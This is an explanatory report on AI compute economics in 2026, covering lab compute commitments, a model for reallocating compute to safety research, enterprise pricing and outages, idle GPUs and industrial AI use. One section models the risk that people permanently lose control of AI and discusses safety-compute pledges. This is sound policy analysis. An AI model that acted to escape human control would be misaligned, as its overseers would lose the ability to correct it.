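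Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, so a dollar spent on serving leaves it about $4.50. If the customers it can't serve would pay as well as those it has, the last dollar it spends on research compute must be worth at least that much to the company. This estimate is rough because some capacity suits training better than serving.

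### Why published commitments differ

Before Anthropic gave an official total in November, estimates of its future spending on compute ranged from $518 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that the lower figure, from Reuters, covered a decade of expected spending and came from an earlier, confidential draft. The higher one, from MarketWatch, combined firm commitments with spending that might never happen.

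| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Reuters, in September | At least this much over a decade, from a confidential draft |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, in October | $417 billion of deals, plus $125–150 billion for later capacity |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware, in October | Deals named in the prospectus, a mix of minimums, upper limits and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo, from the November 2 amendment | Purchase commitments and leases |
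| $900.9 billion | Observer, from the November 10 amendment | The same, updated |

The official total is the highest even though it excludes some possible payments. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) puts these at $150–175 billion, under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount. The largest arrangement is for Google chips due between 2028 and 2031. The Tom's Hardware sum includes $145–170 billion of such deals and is about $637 billion without them. The remaining $258 billion of the November 2 total must come from other agreements or later increases, such as a rise of almost $7 billion in the commitment to Google's cloud.

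About $414 billion of the $518 billion, or 80%, was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The proportion seems to have changed little since. *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note by the advisory firm AdValorem, reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in Anthropic's agreements can be terminated or depends on conditions. That leaves 76% on firmer terms. The most flexible large deal is a lease of Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

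When a lab must pay for computing time whether or not it uses it, any use is better than none. Unless the lab can rent some of this capacity out, changes in the market price don't affect how much of it the lab uses, and other buyers can't get it even if they would now pay more. If demand for Claude fell short of expectations, Anthropic would probably use the surplus for research or cut its token prices, so enterprises would benefit mainly through cheaper tokens.

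These contracts put much of the risk on Anthropic and its investors, because many of its customers have made no matching commitment. About 80% of first-half revenue came from enterprises that pay by use, and many contracts let customers use less or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic has started offering discounts for multi-year contracts with minimum spending, but in June it had only about $10.8 billion in future contracted revenue. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). At its third-quarter pace, it would take in about $68 billion in a year.

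Anthropic accepts this risk partly because the alternatives are expensive short-term compute and dependence on competitors. It is now arranging its own data centers under the name Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the sites and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the compute. Forlini reports that the five-year leases total $125.2 billion before interest.

### How OpenAI divides its compute

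OpenAI has filed to go public, but confidentially, so its compute figures come from leaks, testimony and outside estimates. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. The comparable estimate for Anthropic in 2025 is about 60%. These shares measure spending, include some safety work and can change a lot in a year.

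OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. That implies about $17 billion in 2025, or roughly $0.78 of revenue per dollar of compute. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute was $0.50 in the first half of 2025 and $1.82 a year later.

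OpenAI also moves compute between products. It closed Sora, its video generator, partly to free capacity for other work. Each video clip takes a lot of computation to generate, so even a popular video product can be a poor use of scarce chips if businesses would pay more for the same chip time or researchers could do more with it. A company-wide average would hide such differences between products.

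### Where compute for safety research should come from

Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm. Its benefits spill over to others, so a lab guided by profit will probably do too little of it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful.

In Gan's model, a lab puts a share x of its compute into capability research, s into safety research and i into serving customers:

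x + s + i = 1.

The starting split is 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. The model begins when AI can automate coding and, at the starting split, ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts. A regulator tries to minimize the risk that people permanently lose control of AI during that period, subject to two limits. The first is a service budget, which caps how much service customers may lose compared with the starting split. In the main case, the cap is 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The second is a deadline. No advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the lab.

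The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it gets, so halving its share slows it to about 71% of its former speed. The lab's total compute doubles every six months, so the lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages, and it finishes only 4.1 months later than it would have with the original share.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces the danger in each later month by a factor of e⁻ˢ. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab also learns by studying the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The danger added up over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is

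P = 1 − e⁻ᴴ.

Service to customers is also proportional to the square root of their compute. If their share of compute falls from 45% to i, they lose 1 − √(i/0.45) of their service. If they lose 11.5% of their service, their share of compute is i = 0.45 × 0.885², or 35.2%. Moving the other 9.8 percentage points to safety raises its share from 5% to 14.8%.

The regulator could instead take compute from capability research. Safety knowledge would then have more time to build up before each new advance, although the lab would also spend longer at each dangerous level. On balance, a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces H by 25% more than one taken from customers. However, customers would wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when capability research is finished. How much the second wait hurts them depends on how much of that compute they can use.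 The next table compares the options per unit of compute share moved to safety, starting from the 35.2% split.

| Who gives up compute | Reduction in H | Cost to customers, in the model's units | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.29 | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 4.10 | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 4.10 | 37.1 | 0.111 |

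If customers can use all the freed compute, their share rises to 95% at the end and delay hurts them a lot, so the extra compute for safety should come from them. If they can use none of it, perhaps because the chips were set up for training, their share stays at 45%, and some of the extra compute should come from capability research too. The two sources are equally good if customers' final share would be 63.5%. At that share, finishing would raise the value of their service by √(0.635/0.352) − 1, or about 34%.

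Timing also matters a lot. If safety gets a constant 14.8% of compute, with the increase taken from customers, the modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the regulator concentrates the safety work early, with the same total loss to customers, the probability falls to 51%. More than a third of all compute then goes to safety at first, and the share returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Early safety knowledge protects against all later danger, and customers give up less early on because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would lower the probability by at most another 0.91 percentage points.

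Gan takes the assumed starting risk of 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. Gan also assumes a productivity for safety research, set so that a 12-month pause at the beginning would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. With a starting risk of 25%, the early-safety policy lowers it to 14%. H falls by about half with either starting risk. This halving is the model's main result, and it depends on how productive safety research is.

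Whether to take compute from customers or capability research also depends on other assumptions. With a service budget above 30.2%, capability research should give up compute whatever happens at the end, because each further cut hurts customers more. It should also do so if it starts with more than 64% of the compute, since losing one percentage point then slows it less. But if the value of service falls off more slowly than the square root implies, customers may be the better source even if they can't use the freed compute. Short-run estimates of how buyers respond to token prices suggest that the value falls off faster, which favors taking compute from capability research.

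Gan argues that Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion, because at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes spending on free users. Without it, the minimum is 66%, barely above the 64% line, and that still includes the company's internal use of Claude. The 2025 minimum was 62% even with free users included, just below the line. The case for taking compute from capability research at Anthropic is therefore plausible but uncertain. The model also covers only one lab and represents rivals as a fixed deadline, although a real rival might speed up if it saw the lab slow down.

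### Pledges of compute for safety

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to work on keeping AI that is much smarter than people under human control. Because the pledge was based on a fixed amount, its share of OpenAI's total compute shrank as the company grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data center capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Even if safety researchers had received a fifth of the 2023 capacity for the full four years, that would have been about 2% of the company's capacity by 2025.

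OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

Gan reports that Anthropic, using best-effort labels, estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. If research takes roughly 70% of all its compute, that is about 4% of the total, close to the 5% in Gan's starting split. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to devote much more, at least a third of AI research budgets, to safety and ethical use.

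Recent safety promises mostly don't include a fixed share of compute. Under a White House accord in September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors to assess the controls, but the accord doesn't require them to reserve a share of compute for safety. Hindustan Times reported that after Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe. That promise could do more for safety than a small fixed share of compute, but it would be harder for outsiders to check.

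A fixed share would also be hard to check. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and doesn't plan it by individual workload, so it lacks the records an auditor would need. The same experiment can also make a model safer and more capable, and a lab that had to meet a quota would have a reason to label such experiments as safety research. In Gan's tests, a regulator who had to fix the shares in advance came within 0.28 percentage points of the best informed choice when safety work didn't improve capability. When safety work did improve capability, the gap could reach 5.9 points even with the smallest budget.

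## Enterprises: reliable service and predictable bills

Enterprises provide most of Anthropic's revenue. A typical enterprise uses a model in a process it already runs, such as answering customers or checking invoices, and, unlike a lab, values compute for what it adds to that process.

Suppose an insurer has 500 claims handlers who each cost $50 an hour, and a model that reads documents and drafts replies saves them a fifth of their time. Each month they send the model 1 billion tokens and get back 100 million, which costs $6,000 at late-2026 prices, or $34 per working hour. If the model goes down for an hour, the insurer loses $5,000 of staff time, almost 150 times the price of the tokens. The loss is smaller if the work can wait until later in the day.

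A sudden price rise harms an enterprise mainly by pushing it over budget. If token prices doubled, the insurer would pay another $6,000 a month, far less than the $880,000 of time the model saves. But if the department had to switch the model off until someone approved more money, it would lose $40,000 of time each working day. For a software company that resells a model's output, tokens may be one of the largest costs, and doubling their price could wipe out its profit.

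Many firms don't report gains on this scale. In a September 2026 survey that the data software company Cloudera commissioned, only 23% of IT decision-makers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa said AI returned more than it cost, and 57% said they broke even, according to ITWeb's *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink*. A firm that only breaks even is much less able to absorb a price rise.

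### Buying tokens or running accelerators

An enterprise can buy tokens from a model provider, or it can rent or own accelerators and run a model itself. A token buyer pays only for what it uses, and the provider bears the cost of idle chips. However, the provider also sets the prices and usage limits, and other customers' traffic can slow the service down. A firm with its own accelerators avoids that competition but pays for every hour, busy or not. Its cost per busy hour is

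hourly price ÷ share of hours in use.

VentureBeat's *FOMO is why enterprises pay for GPUs they don't use* put the on-demand price of Nvidia's H100, an older but still common chip, at around $3.93 an hour in April. At $4 an hour, a chip in use 60% of the time costs $6.67 per hour of use, and one in use 5% of the time costs $80. VentureBeat estimates that buying chips pays off after 12 to 18 months, but only if they are in use more than 60% of the time.

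Firms also consider more than the average price when choosing where to run AI. In Cloudera's survey, 82% of the same group said rules about where data may be kept influenced that choice. ITWeb reports that in a June survey, 47% of South African organizations had moved an AI workload because of higher or more volatile costs. Firms that run their own machines get steadier bills, but the bills are lower only if the machines stay busy.

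### What each service class costs

Token buyers can often choose a service class, a level of speed, priority or reliability with its own price. OpenAI's *Pricing* for GPT-5.6 Sol in September and Anthropic's *Pricing* for Claude Opus 5.5 in October listed the same standard rates of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI described its rates as promotional and guaranteed them only until November 21. The table shows the insurer's monthly bill for 1 billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens.

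| Class | What the customer gets | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | An answer right away, if capacity allows | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Batch | An answer later, within a day at OpenAI | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Flex | A slower answer, and sometimes none | $3,000 | Not listed |
| Fast | Quicker output | $12,000 | $12,000 |

Flex and batch cost the same. According to OpenAI, flex responses are slower and capacity is occasionally unavailable, so flex suits a program that can try again a few minutes later. Batch is better for processing a large set of documents that nobody needs until the next day.

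OpenAI's fast class was called Priority processing until July 30. In April, OpenAI's *Priority Processing for API Customers* listed a 99.9% uptime commitment and a minimum speed for GPT-5.4 mini. Anthropic's fast mode is still a research preview, and the company's price list describes it only as faster. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* (2026) lists a newer, even faster OpenAI class, Ultrafast, at six times the standard rate.

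Under priority pricing, the insurer can split its work among classes. If it runs half of the work overnight as batch and a fifth in the fast class, it pays $5,700, less than if everything were standard.

The details of a job can change the bill as much as the class does. OpenAI charges more for very long requests. If every request were that long, its standard bill would be $11,000, while Anthropic's would stay at $6,000. Both companies give large discounts on text they have recently processed. If 60% of the input were repeated instructions, the bill would fall to about $3,840 at OpenAI and $3,720 at Anthropic, plus a small charge for storing the text. Restricting processing to a particular region can add 10%.

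Reserved throughput is the closest a token buyer can get to having its own chips. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes Priority Tier, in which a customer committed to a number of tokens per minute on one version of a model for up to a year. Requests within that amount went ahead of all others, with a target of 99.5% uptime, and requests beyond it received standard service. To cover its average traffic in working hours, the insurer would have to reserve about 95,000 input and 9,500 output tokens a minute, but it would use them for only 176 of the month's 720 hours. If a provider charged the standard rate for every reserved token, used or not, the bill would be about $24,500.

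Anthropic no longer sells these commitments, and existing ones don't cover its newest models. Standard service, which most customers now use, has only "best-effort availability", though large customers can negotiate their own terms.

### Outages and caps in 2026

Claude's API was up 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8, 2026, Hindustan Times reported, while software companies typically promise 99.99%. Over 90 days, 98.95% uptime is the equivalent of 22.7 hours of downtime, compared with 13 minutes at 99.99%.

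Reliability has improved since then. On June 10, Anthropic's status page showed 99.17% uptime for the API (Anthropic, 2026), and figures the company published on August 26 showed 99.46% (Anthropic, 2026).

| Uptime | Where the figure comes from | Downtime in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | Usual commitment for cloud software | 13 minutes |
| 99.9% | OpenAI's commitment for Priority processing, April | 2.2 hours |
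| 99.5% | Anthropic's target for Priority Tier | 10.8 hours |
| 99.46% | Claude API, to August 26 | 11.7 hours |
| 99.17% | Claude API, to June 10 | 17.9 hours |
| 98.95% | Claude API, to April 8 | 22.7 hours |

The number of incidents across all of Anthropic's services also fell, from 54 in July to 13 in September, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026). But on November 13 a disruption hit the Claude app, the API and the coding tool for about two and a half hours, according to Anthropic's incident log (2026). Some outages are caused by software faults rather than a shortage of chips.

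A firm can use these figures to decide whether faster service is worth its price. With uptime of 98.95%, the insurer would lose about 1.8 working hours a month. A class with 99.9% uptime would save it about $8,400 of staff time for an extra $6,000. If standard uptime were 99.46%, the saving would drop to about $3,900 and the upgrade would not pay for itself on reliability alone.

Requests can also fail while a service is officially up. Datadog's *AI Is Hitting Operational Limits as Companies Rush to Scale* (2026) found that around 5% of AI requests failed among thousands of customers of its monitoring software. Capacity limits caused nearly 60% of these failures, which is about 3% of all requests. If failures were independent, an agent that makes 20 requests per task would have at least one capacity failure in 46% of its tasks. Retrying usually works, but it takes time and adds traffic, and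 Datadog lists excessive retries among the causes of failure.

Some firms protect themselves by using several providers. Datadog found that 69% of companies use three or more models. Retool, which makes software for building business applications, preferred Claude for its agent product but switched to an OpenAI model because of the outages. Switching also takes work, because a process tuned to one model needs to be tested again with another.

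Providers also limited how much customers could use. In late March, Anthropic tightened its limits on weekdays from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time (8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New York). One user who hadn't reached the limit of Anthropic's coding tool for weeks then hit it in about 45 minutes. On April 10, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned software platform, announced caps on its Copilot coding assistant, and users who reached them had to wait or change models, The Decoder reported. Windsurf, another coding tool, introduced daily and weekly quotas. Such caps keep a service running, but they block urgent repairs as well as experiments that could wait.

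### From flat fees to token billing

Flat fees make caps hard to avoid. Once users have paid, another request costs them nothing, so they have reason to use the model even for work of little value. GitHub (2026) explained that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a Copilot user the same, and that it could no longer absorb the extra cost. It also temporarily stopped businesses from signing up for Copilot on their own. Since June 1 it has charged for tokens through AI Credits. OpenAI had already switched enterprise billing for Codex, its coding tool, from per message to per token in April.

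A Copilot Business seat still costs $19 a month, but that now buys $19 of credits. In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session on Claude Opus 5 uses 62.5 cents of tokens. At that rate, a programmer could run one session every working day within the allowance, but three a day would cost about $41 a month.

Companies can share credits among their staff, so light users offset heavy ones. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises* gives the example of 100 Business users sharing a pool of 190,000 credits, worth $1,900. For the first three months, existing customers got $30 of credits per user instead of $19. If a company with 100 users used its full $3,000 of credits in August and the same amount in September, its bill would have risen 58%, from $1,900 to $3,000, with no change in token prices.

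Token billing discourages low-value requests, so it suits a shortage better than caps do. It also moves the risk of heavy use from the provider to the customer. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which advises Microsoft's customers, warns that token use is hard to predict and control. GitHub lets administrators set a budget, but it no longer switches users to a cheaper model when their allowance runs out, so the company must pay for the extra use or let the work stop. Individual subscribers can buy more credits, but GitHub may limit how many (GitHub, 2026).

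Bills can rise even when token prices fall. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5, but Datadog found that the average request from a typical team used more than twice as many tokens as before. A 20% price cut combined with a doubling of tokens raises the bill by 60%. In Cloudera's survey, 85% of decision-makers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had limited or redesigned uses of AI because of rising token consumption. Cloudera sells software for running AI on a firm's own systems as well as in the cloud, so it benefits from concern about token use.

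When money or capacity runs short, a firm has to rank its own uses. In *A framework for prioritizing compute*, a paper for the consultancy PwC, Dolen and Hawk (2026) suggest that low-impact personalization and trial projects with no route to wider use may need to wait. They give the highest rank to uses that raise output across the economy, but a firm that pays for the tokens has little reason to put benefits to the economy above its own.

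### Do most enterprise accelerators sit idle?

If enterprises hold large amounts of unused capacity, they are causing part of the shortage themselves. *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion article for TechRadar, contrasts idle corporate chips with start-ups that can't get compute. Sherman works for io.net, a marketplace for computing capacity that would gain if firms rented out their spare chips.

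Cast AI's *Kubernetes optimization report* (2026) found average GPU utilization of 5% in clusters running Kubernetes, software that assigns programs to machines. Cast AI, which sells tools that reduce waste in such clusters, measured use directly on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, with GPU data from January 2025 to April 2026. The sample covered 23,000 clusters, according to *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (Knowles, 2026).

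Cast AI says the 5% means that organizations have about 20 times as much GPU capacity as their programs use at any given moment. The figure is an average level of use, so it doesn't show how many chips are unused. A firm with 5 fully busy chips and 95 unused ones averages 5% and could give up the 95. A firm with 100 chips that are each busy for 5% of each hour, in short bursts, also averages 5%, but it might have no chip it could give up entirely.

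"Utilization" also has several meanings. The University of Chicago's *Utilization* reports that jobs held 77.7% of the available GPU-hours on one of its clusters, but warns that the scheduler doesn't track whether those chips were busy. In Cast AI's report, a cluster with a separate chip for each job is about 100% utilized if utilization is measured by comparing chips requested with chips provided. SemiAnalysis' *GPU utilization* explains that the usual monitoring reading shows only that a program is on the chip, so a chip that appears busy may be doing little. TechRadar's *Uncovering the operational blind spots driving GPU overspend*, by a Datadog executive, adds that a job can reserve several GPUs while most of its work runs on an ordinary processor.

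The sample isn't typical of all enterprises either. The organizations in it later enabled Cast AI's automation, so they probably had more waste than most. VentureBeat notes that the sample also leaves out AI labs doing dedicated training. The method of averaging could matter too. Cast AI found one cluster of 136 H200s, a newer Nvidia chip, that was 49% utilized. If there were also 99 single-chip clusters at 4.5%, the average would be 5% across clusters but 30% across chips.

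Even so, 5% is low. A chip that runs at full load for 40 hours a week and otherwise sits idle has a utilization of 24%. Laurent Gil, Cast AI's president, considers about 30% a reasonable target for a cluster that people manage by hand. The founder of DevZero, another company in this business, mentions clusters of 96 GPUs running at 23% in TechNewsWorld. The evidence supports the claim that Cast AI's customers waste a lot of capacity, but not the claim that other users could have 95% of enterprise chips.

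### Why firms keep spare capacity

Some idle capacity is worth paying for. A firm gains from keeping a spare chip if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance of needing it in a given hour, L is the loss if it isn't there and c is its hourly cost. With a cost of $4 and a loss of $500, the firm should keep the chip if it needs it more than 0.8% of the time. A chip that works one hour in a hundred then looks almost entirely wasted but still earns its keep.

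The shortage strengthens this motive. Gil described to VentureBeat how a firm waits weeks or months for GPUs, then gets a call offering 36 of the 48 it asked for on a one- or three-year contract. Five other companies are ready to take them, so the firm signs before it knows whether it needs them all. It keeps any it doesn't need because getting them back could take months.

Keeping its own chips can be sensible for one firm but wasteful for firms as a group. Suppose ten firms each need one chip 5% of the time, at unrelated moments. If each keeps its own, they hold ten chips. If they share three, they run short only about one hour in a thousand, and seven chips are free for others. A firm that keeps its own chip also makes everyone else wait longer without being charged for the delay, and the longer wait gives other firms more reason to keep their own chips too.

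Sharing is easiest inside one company. ALLEN Digital, an online learning company, ran seven models on separate machines that were idle most of the time. Cast AI, which supplied the sharing software, says the company saved 20% at first by letting several models take turns on the same GPU, and 30–40% once it had combined more of them. ALLEN Digital eventually saved more than 70%, partly by using smaller machines and cheaper capacity that the cloud company could take back.

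Sharing between companies is harder, because a firm will release a chip only if it trusts that it can get one back quickly. Firms that buy tokens already share chips, since thousands of customers use the same provider's hardware. This works less well when all the customers need the chips at once, and Anthropic's tighter limits applied during those hours, when offices on the American East Coast were open.

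## Traditional industries: simulation, on-site systems and small budgets

Compute is worth as much to a factory or farm as it saves in a physical process, for example by reducing scrapped parts or wasted fertilizer. *AI in manufacturing*, a study of European factories by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists eleven uses of AI in production, from predicting breakdowns to designing lighter parts. Some of this work can wait for days, while some needs a result in under a second. The same is true on farms, on roads and in hospitals. The table shows the typical case.

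| Use | Can it wait? | Where it runs | Must the data stay in the country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering simulation, such as a virtual crash test | Yes, until a design deadline | Any large computer | Rarely, except for weapons and other controlled designs |
| Inspecting products on a line | No, often not even a second | In the factory | Rarely, but firms guard images of their products |
| Scheduling production and repairs | Minutes to hours | Factory or cloud | Rarely |
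| Spotting weeds from a sprayer or obstacles from a car | No | On the machine | Little data leaves the machine |
| Forecasting harvests and demand, planning routes | Usually hours | Anywhere | Rarely |
| Reading medical scans | Hours, but minutes in an emergency | Hospital or cloud | Often |
| Clinical notes and other office work | Seconds to hours | Mostly cloud | Often for patient records |

Among traditional industries' uses of computing power, engineering simulation comes closest to a frontier lab's demand. A carmaker may simulate hundreds of versions of a part on many processors at once before settling on a design, then need very little computing for months. Waiting overnight does almost no harm, but missing the design deadline can delay the whole car. Many simulations also need more precise arithmetic than AI does, so the newest accelerators, which are built mainly for fast low-precision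 calculation, don't always suit them.

Farming and transport often need a small computer on the machine. A sprayer that uses a camera to find weeds may pass them before a distant data center returns a result, and many fields have a poor signal. Planning can run elsewhere. Microsoft (2026) said on a January earnings call that the farm cooperative Land O'Lakes uses Microsoft's AI platform for precision farming, which adjusts seed, water and fertilizer to each part of a field.

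Paperwork is one fast-growing use of AI in health care. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, which drafts clinical notes, helped document 21 million patient visits in the last quarter of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Laws or contracts often require hospitals to keep such records in the country, so they may not be able to use spare chips abroad.

### A bearing in a steelworks

In continuous casting, molten steel hardens as it moves along a row of rollers. The rollers turn in bearings, and a worn bearing can stop the machine. The OECD describes models that predict this wear from vibration and sound. The example below uses invented figures to work out what such a system is worth.

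Suppose the machine has 200 bearings, each with a sensor that takes 20,000 two-byte readings a second. Together the sensors produce 8 megabytes a second, or about 690 gigabytes a day. A computer beside the machine checks the readings for changes in vibration, compares them with records of past failures, and estimates the chance that each bearing will fail before the next planned stop.

Engineers then decide whether to wait. Every hour of stoppage costs $20,000 in lost output. A bearing that fails without warning stops the machine for 12 hours and costs $240,000. Stopping early to replace it takes 3 hours and costs $60,000, while replacing it at the next planned stop costs no extra output. If p is the chance that it fails before then, an early stop pays when

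p × $240,000 > $60,000,

which means when p is above 25%.

Without the system, the works would have five such failures a year. The system catches four of them in time, saving $180,000 each, but also causes two needless stops. The net gain is $600,000 a year, or about $68 for each hour the system runs. An hour without the system therefore costs far less than an hour without the casting machine. The loss from a short break is probably below $68 an hour, because bearings tend to wear out over days or weeks and the system can catch up afterward.

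The calculation also needs little computing power. If the model performs 100 million operations per second for each bearing, 200 bearings require 20 billion. Microsoft's Maia 200 accelerator can perform more than 10 quadrillion per second at low precision, at least 500,000 times as many. Renting an H100 full-time at $4 an hour would cost about $35,000 a year, and it would sit idle nearly all that time. An ordinary industrial PC can do the work, keeps running if the internet connection fails, and keeps production data on site. However, someone has to maintain it, which a small factory may find harder than paying a cloud bill. Retraining the model takes more computing power but can be done overnight on rented machines.

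A camera that checks finished steel strip at the same works has much less time to return a result. If the strip moves at 10 meters a second and the result comes five seconds late, the defect has moved another 50 meters. If the line has to stop whenever the camera system fails, each hour of failure loses an hour of output. In that case the works should buy a second local computer as a backup, but a place in a large cluster would still not help.

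Sensors can cost more than computing. The OECD considers predictive maintenance easiest to justify for costly equipment that runs around the clock, such as a steel rolling mill. Owners of older, simpler machines, such as textile spinning equipment, may do better to repair or replace them as they fail.

### How many firms use AI

The main American figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees, divided into six panels that each answer every 12 weeks for a year (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). About 117,000 firms, or 10%, answered extra questions on AI between November 2025 and February 2026. The core question is whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks. In the period to May 3, 19.8% had done so (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With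 at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys firms with at least 10 employees on whether they use any of a list of AI technologies. In 2025, 20.0% did, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*.

| Sector | US firms, spring 2026 | EU firms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors surveyed | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| Information and communication | 39.7% | Over 60% |
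| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | Not in the total |
| Manufacturing | About 13% | 17.3% |
| Retail | About 14% | Not listed |
| Transport and storage | Below average | 11.2% |
| Construction | Below average | 10.8% |
| Farms | Excluded | Excluded |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the American survey includes very small firms and covers only the last two weeks. The EU figures for manufacturing, transport and construction come from Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026*, where they are labelled 2024. They are probably for 2025, since the OECD's 2024 figure for manufacturing is 10.6%.

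The American manufacturing figure comes from *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026), an article about a report in which the software vendor Digit found that 87% of facilities still had no AI. The quadrupling in the title is doubtful because the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. Some of the increase may come from the new wording. Eurostat's series has a similar problem because Eurostat added an eighth technology to its list in 2025.

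Neither survey covers farms. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists agriculture among the sectors that lag nationally, but with farms excluded, the category consists mainly of forestry, fishing and services to farmers.

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of American firms used it last winter, and those firms accounted for 32% of employment. In the EU, 55% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in 2025, compared with 17% of those with 10 to 49.

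Industrial firms use much of their AI for office work. In 2024, 4.6% of EU manufacturers used AI to analyze text, while 2.7% used image recognition and 2.8% used AI to improve production processes. Bonney and colleagues found that, across all sectors, 52% of American firms with AI used it in sales and marketing, and that production and distribution were among the least common uses. Giving a factory better access to compute because it makes steel would therefore mostly speed up its office work.

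Industrial use of AI may be catching up. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares how many workers in five sectors, including health care and retail, report using generative AI on the job. Growth over the past year was strongest in manufacturing.

### Is compute what industry lacks?

A shortage of compute probably doesn't explain low use, because most firms without AI don't complain about cost. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, reports the reasons such firms gave Eurostat for not using AI. Of those that had considered it, 70% cited a lack of expertise, 54% cited unclear legal consequences and only 18% said AI wasn't useful to them.

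The OECD reports similar answers from manufacturers in 2024. Just over 7.5% of all manufacturers cited a lack of expertise, 5.0% problems with data, 4.8% incompatible equipment or software, and 3.9% cost. The cost figure may include compute, but firms cited cost only about half as often as expertise. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports nearly the same ratio for large firms across all sectors in 2025. It also reports that 5.5% of large firms and 5.7% of medium-sized firms cited cost. Large firms should cite cost much less often than medium-sized ones if money for chips were the main obstacle.

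American firms give different reasons for not using AI. Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that 63% of the state's firms with no plans to use AI said it didn't apply to their business. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge, 7% cost and 6% a lack of skilled workers. The state's results closely match the national ones. The difference from Europe is probably due to which firms answered the question. Smith's figures include firms that may never have given AI much thought, while the European percentages cover only the 11% of firms that had considered it but didn't go ahead. Together, the surveys suggest that most firms without AI see no use for it, and that those that do see a use often lack people who could set it up.

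Some evidence suggests that compute matters too. The OECD cites a survey of 247 industrial firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in which 24% named inadequate IT infrastructure as an obstacle, about as many as named a lack of data or of AI specialists. Inadequate infrastructure can mean old networks and control systems as well as too little computing power. The OECD also lists high computational cost as a barrier to AI-assisted design, and recommends dedicated computing centers for manufacturers' simulations.

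Compute can sometimes make up for missing data. With five bearing failures a year, the steelworks would need ten years to collect 50 examples. It could instead simulate failures and train the model on those. The OECD mentions Phantasma Labs, a company whose models learn from millions of artificial scenarios and need little historical data. A firm that says it lacks data may therefore need more compute once it finds someone who can build such a simulation.

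The surveys also count firms rather than chip-hours, so a carmaker that is short of simulation time and a bakery that drafts emails with a chatbot each count as one user. Most industrial firms don't use AI, probably because they lack the skills or data or don't find it relevant, but a few heavy users could still be short of compute. If a government reserved capacity for industry as a whole, either those few firms would take most of it or much of it would sit idle.

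### Memory for cars and machines

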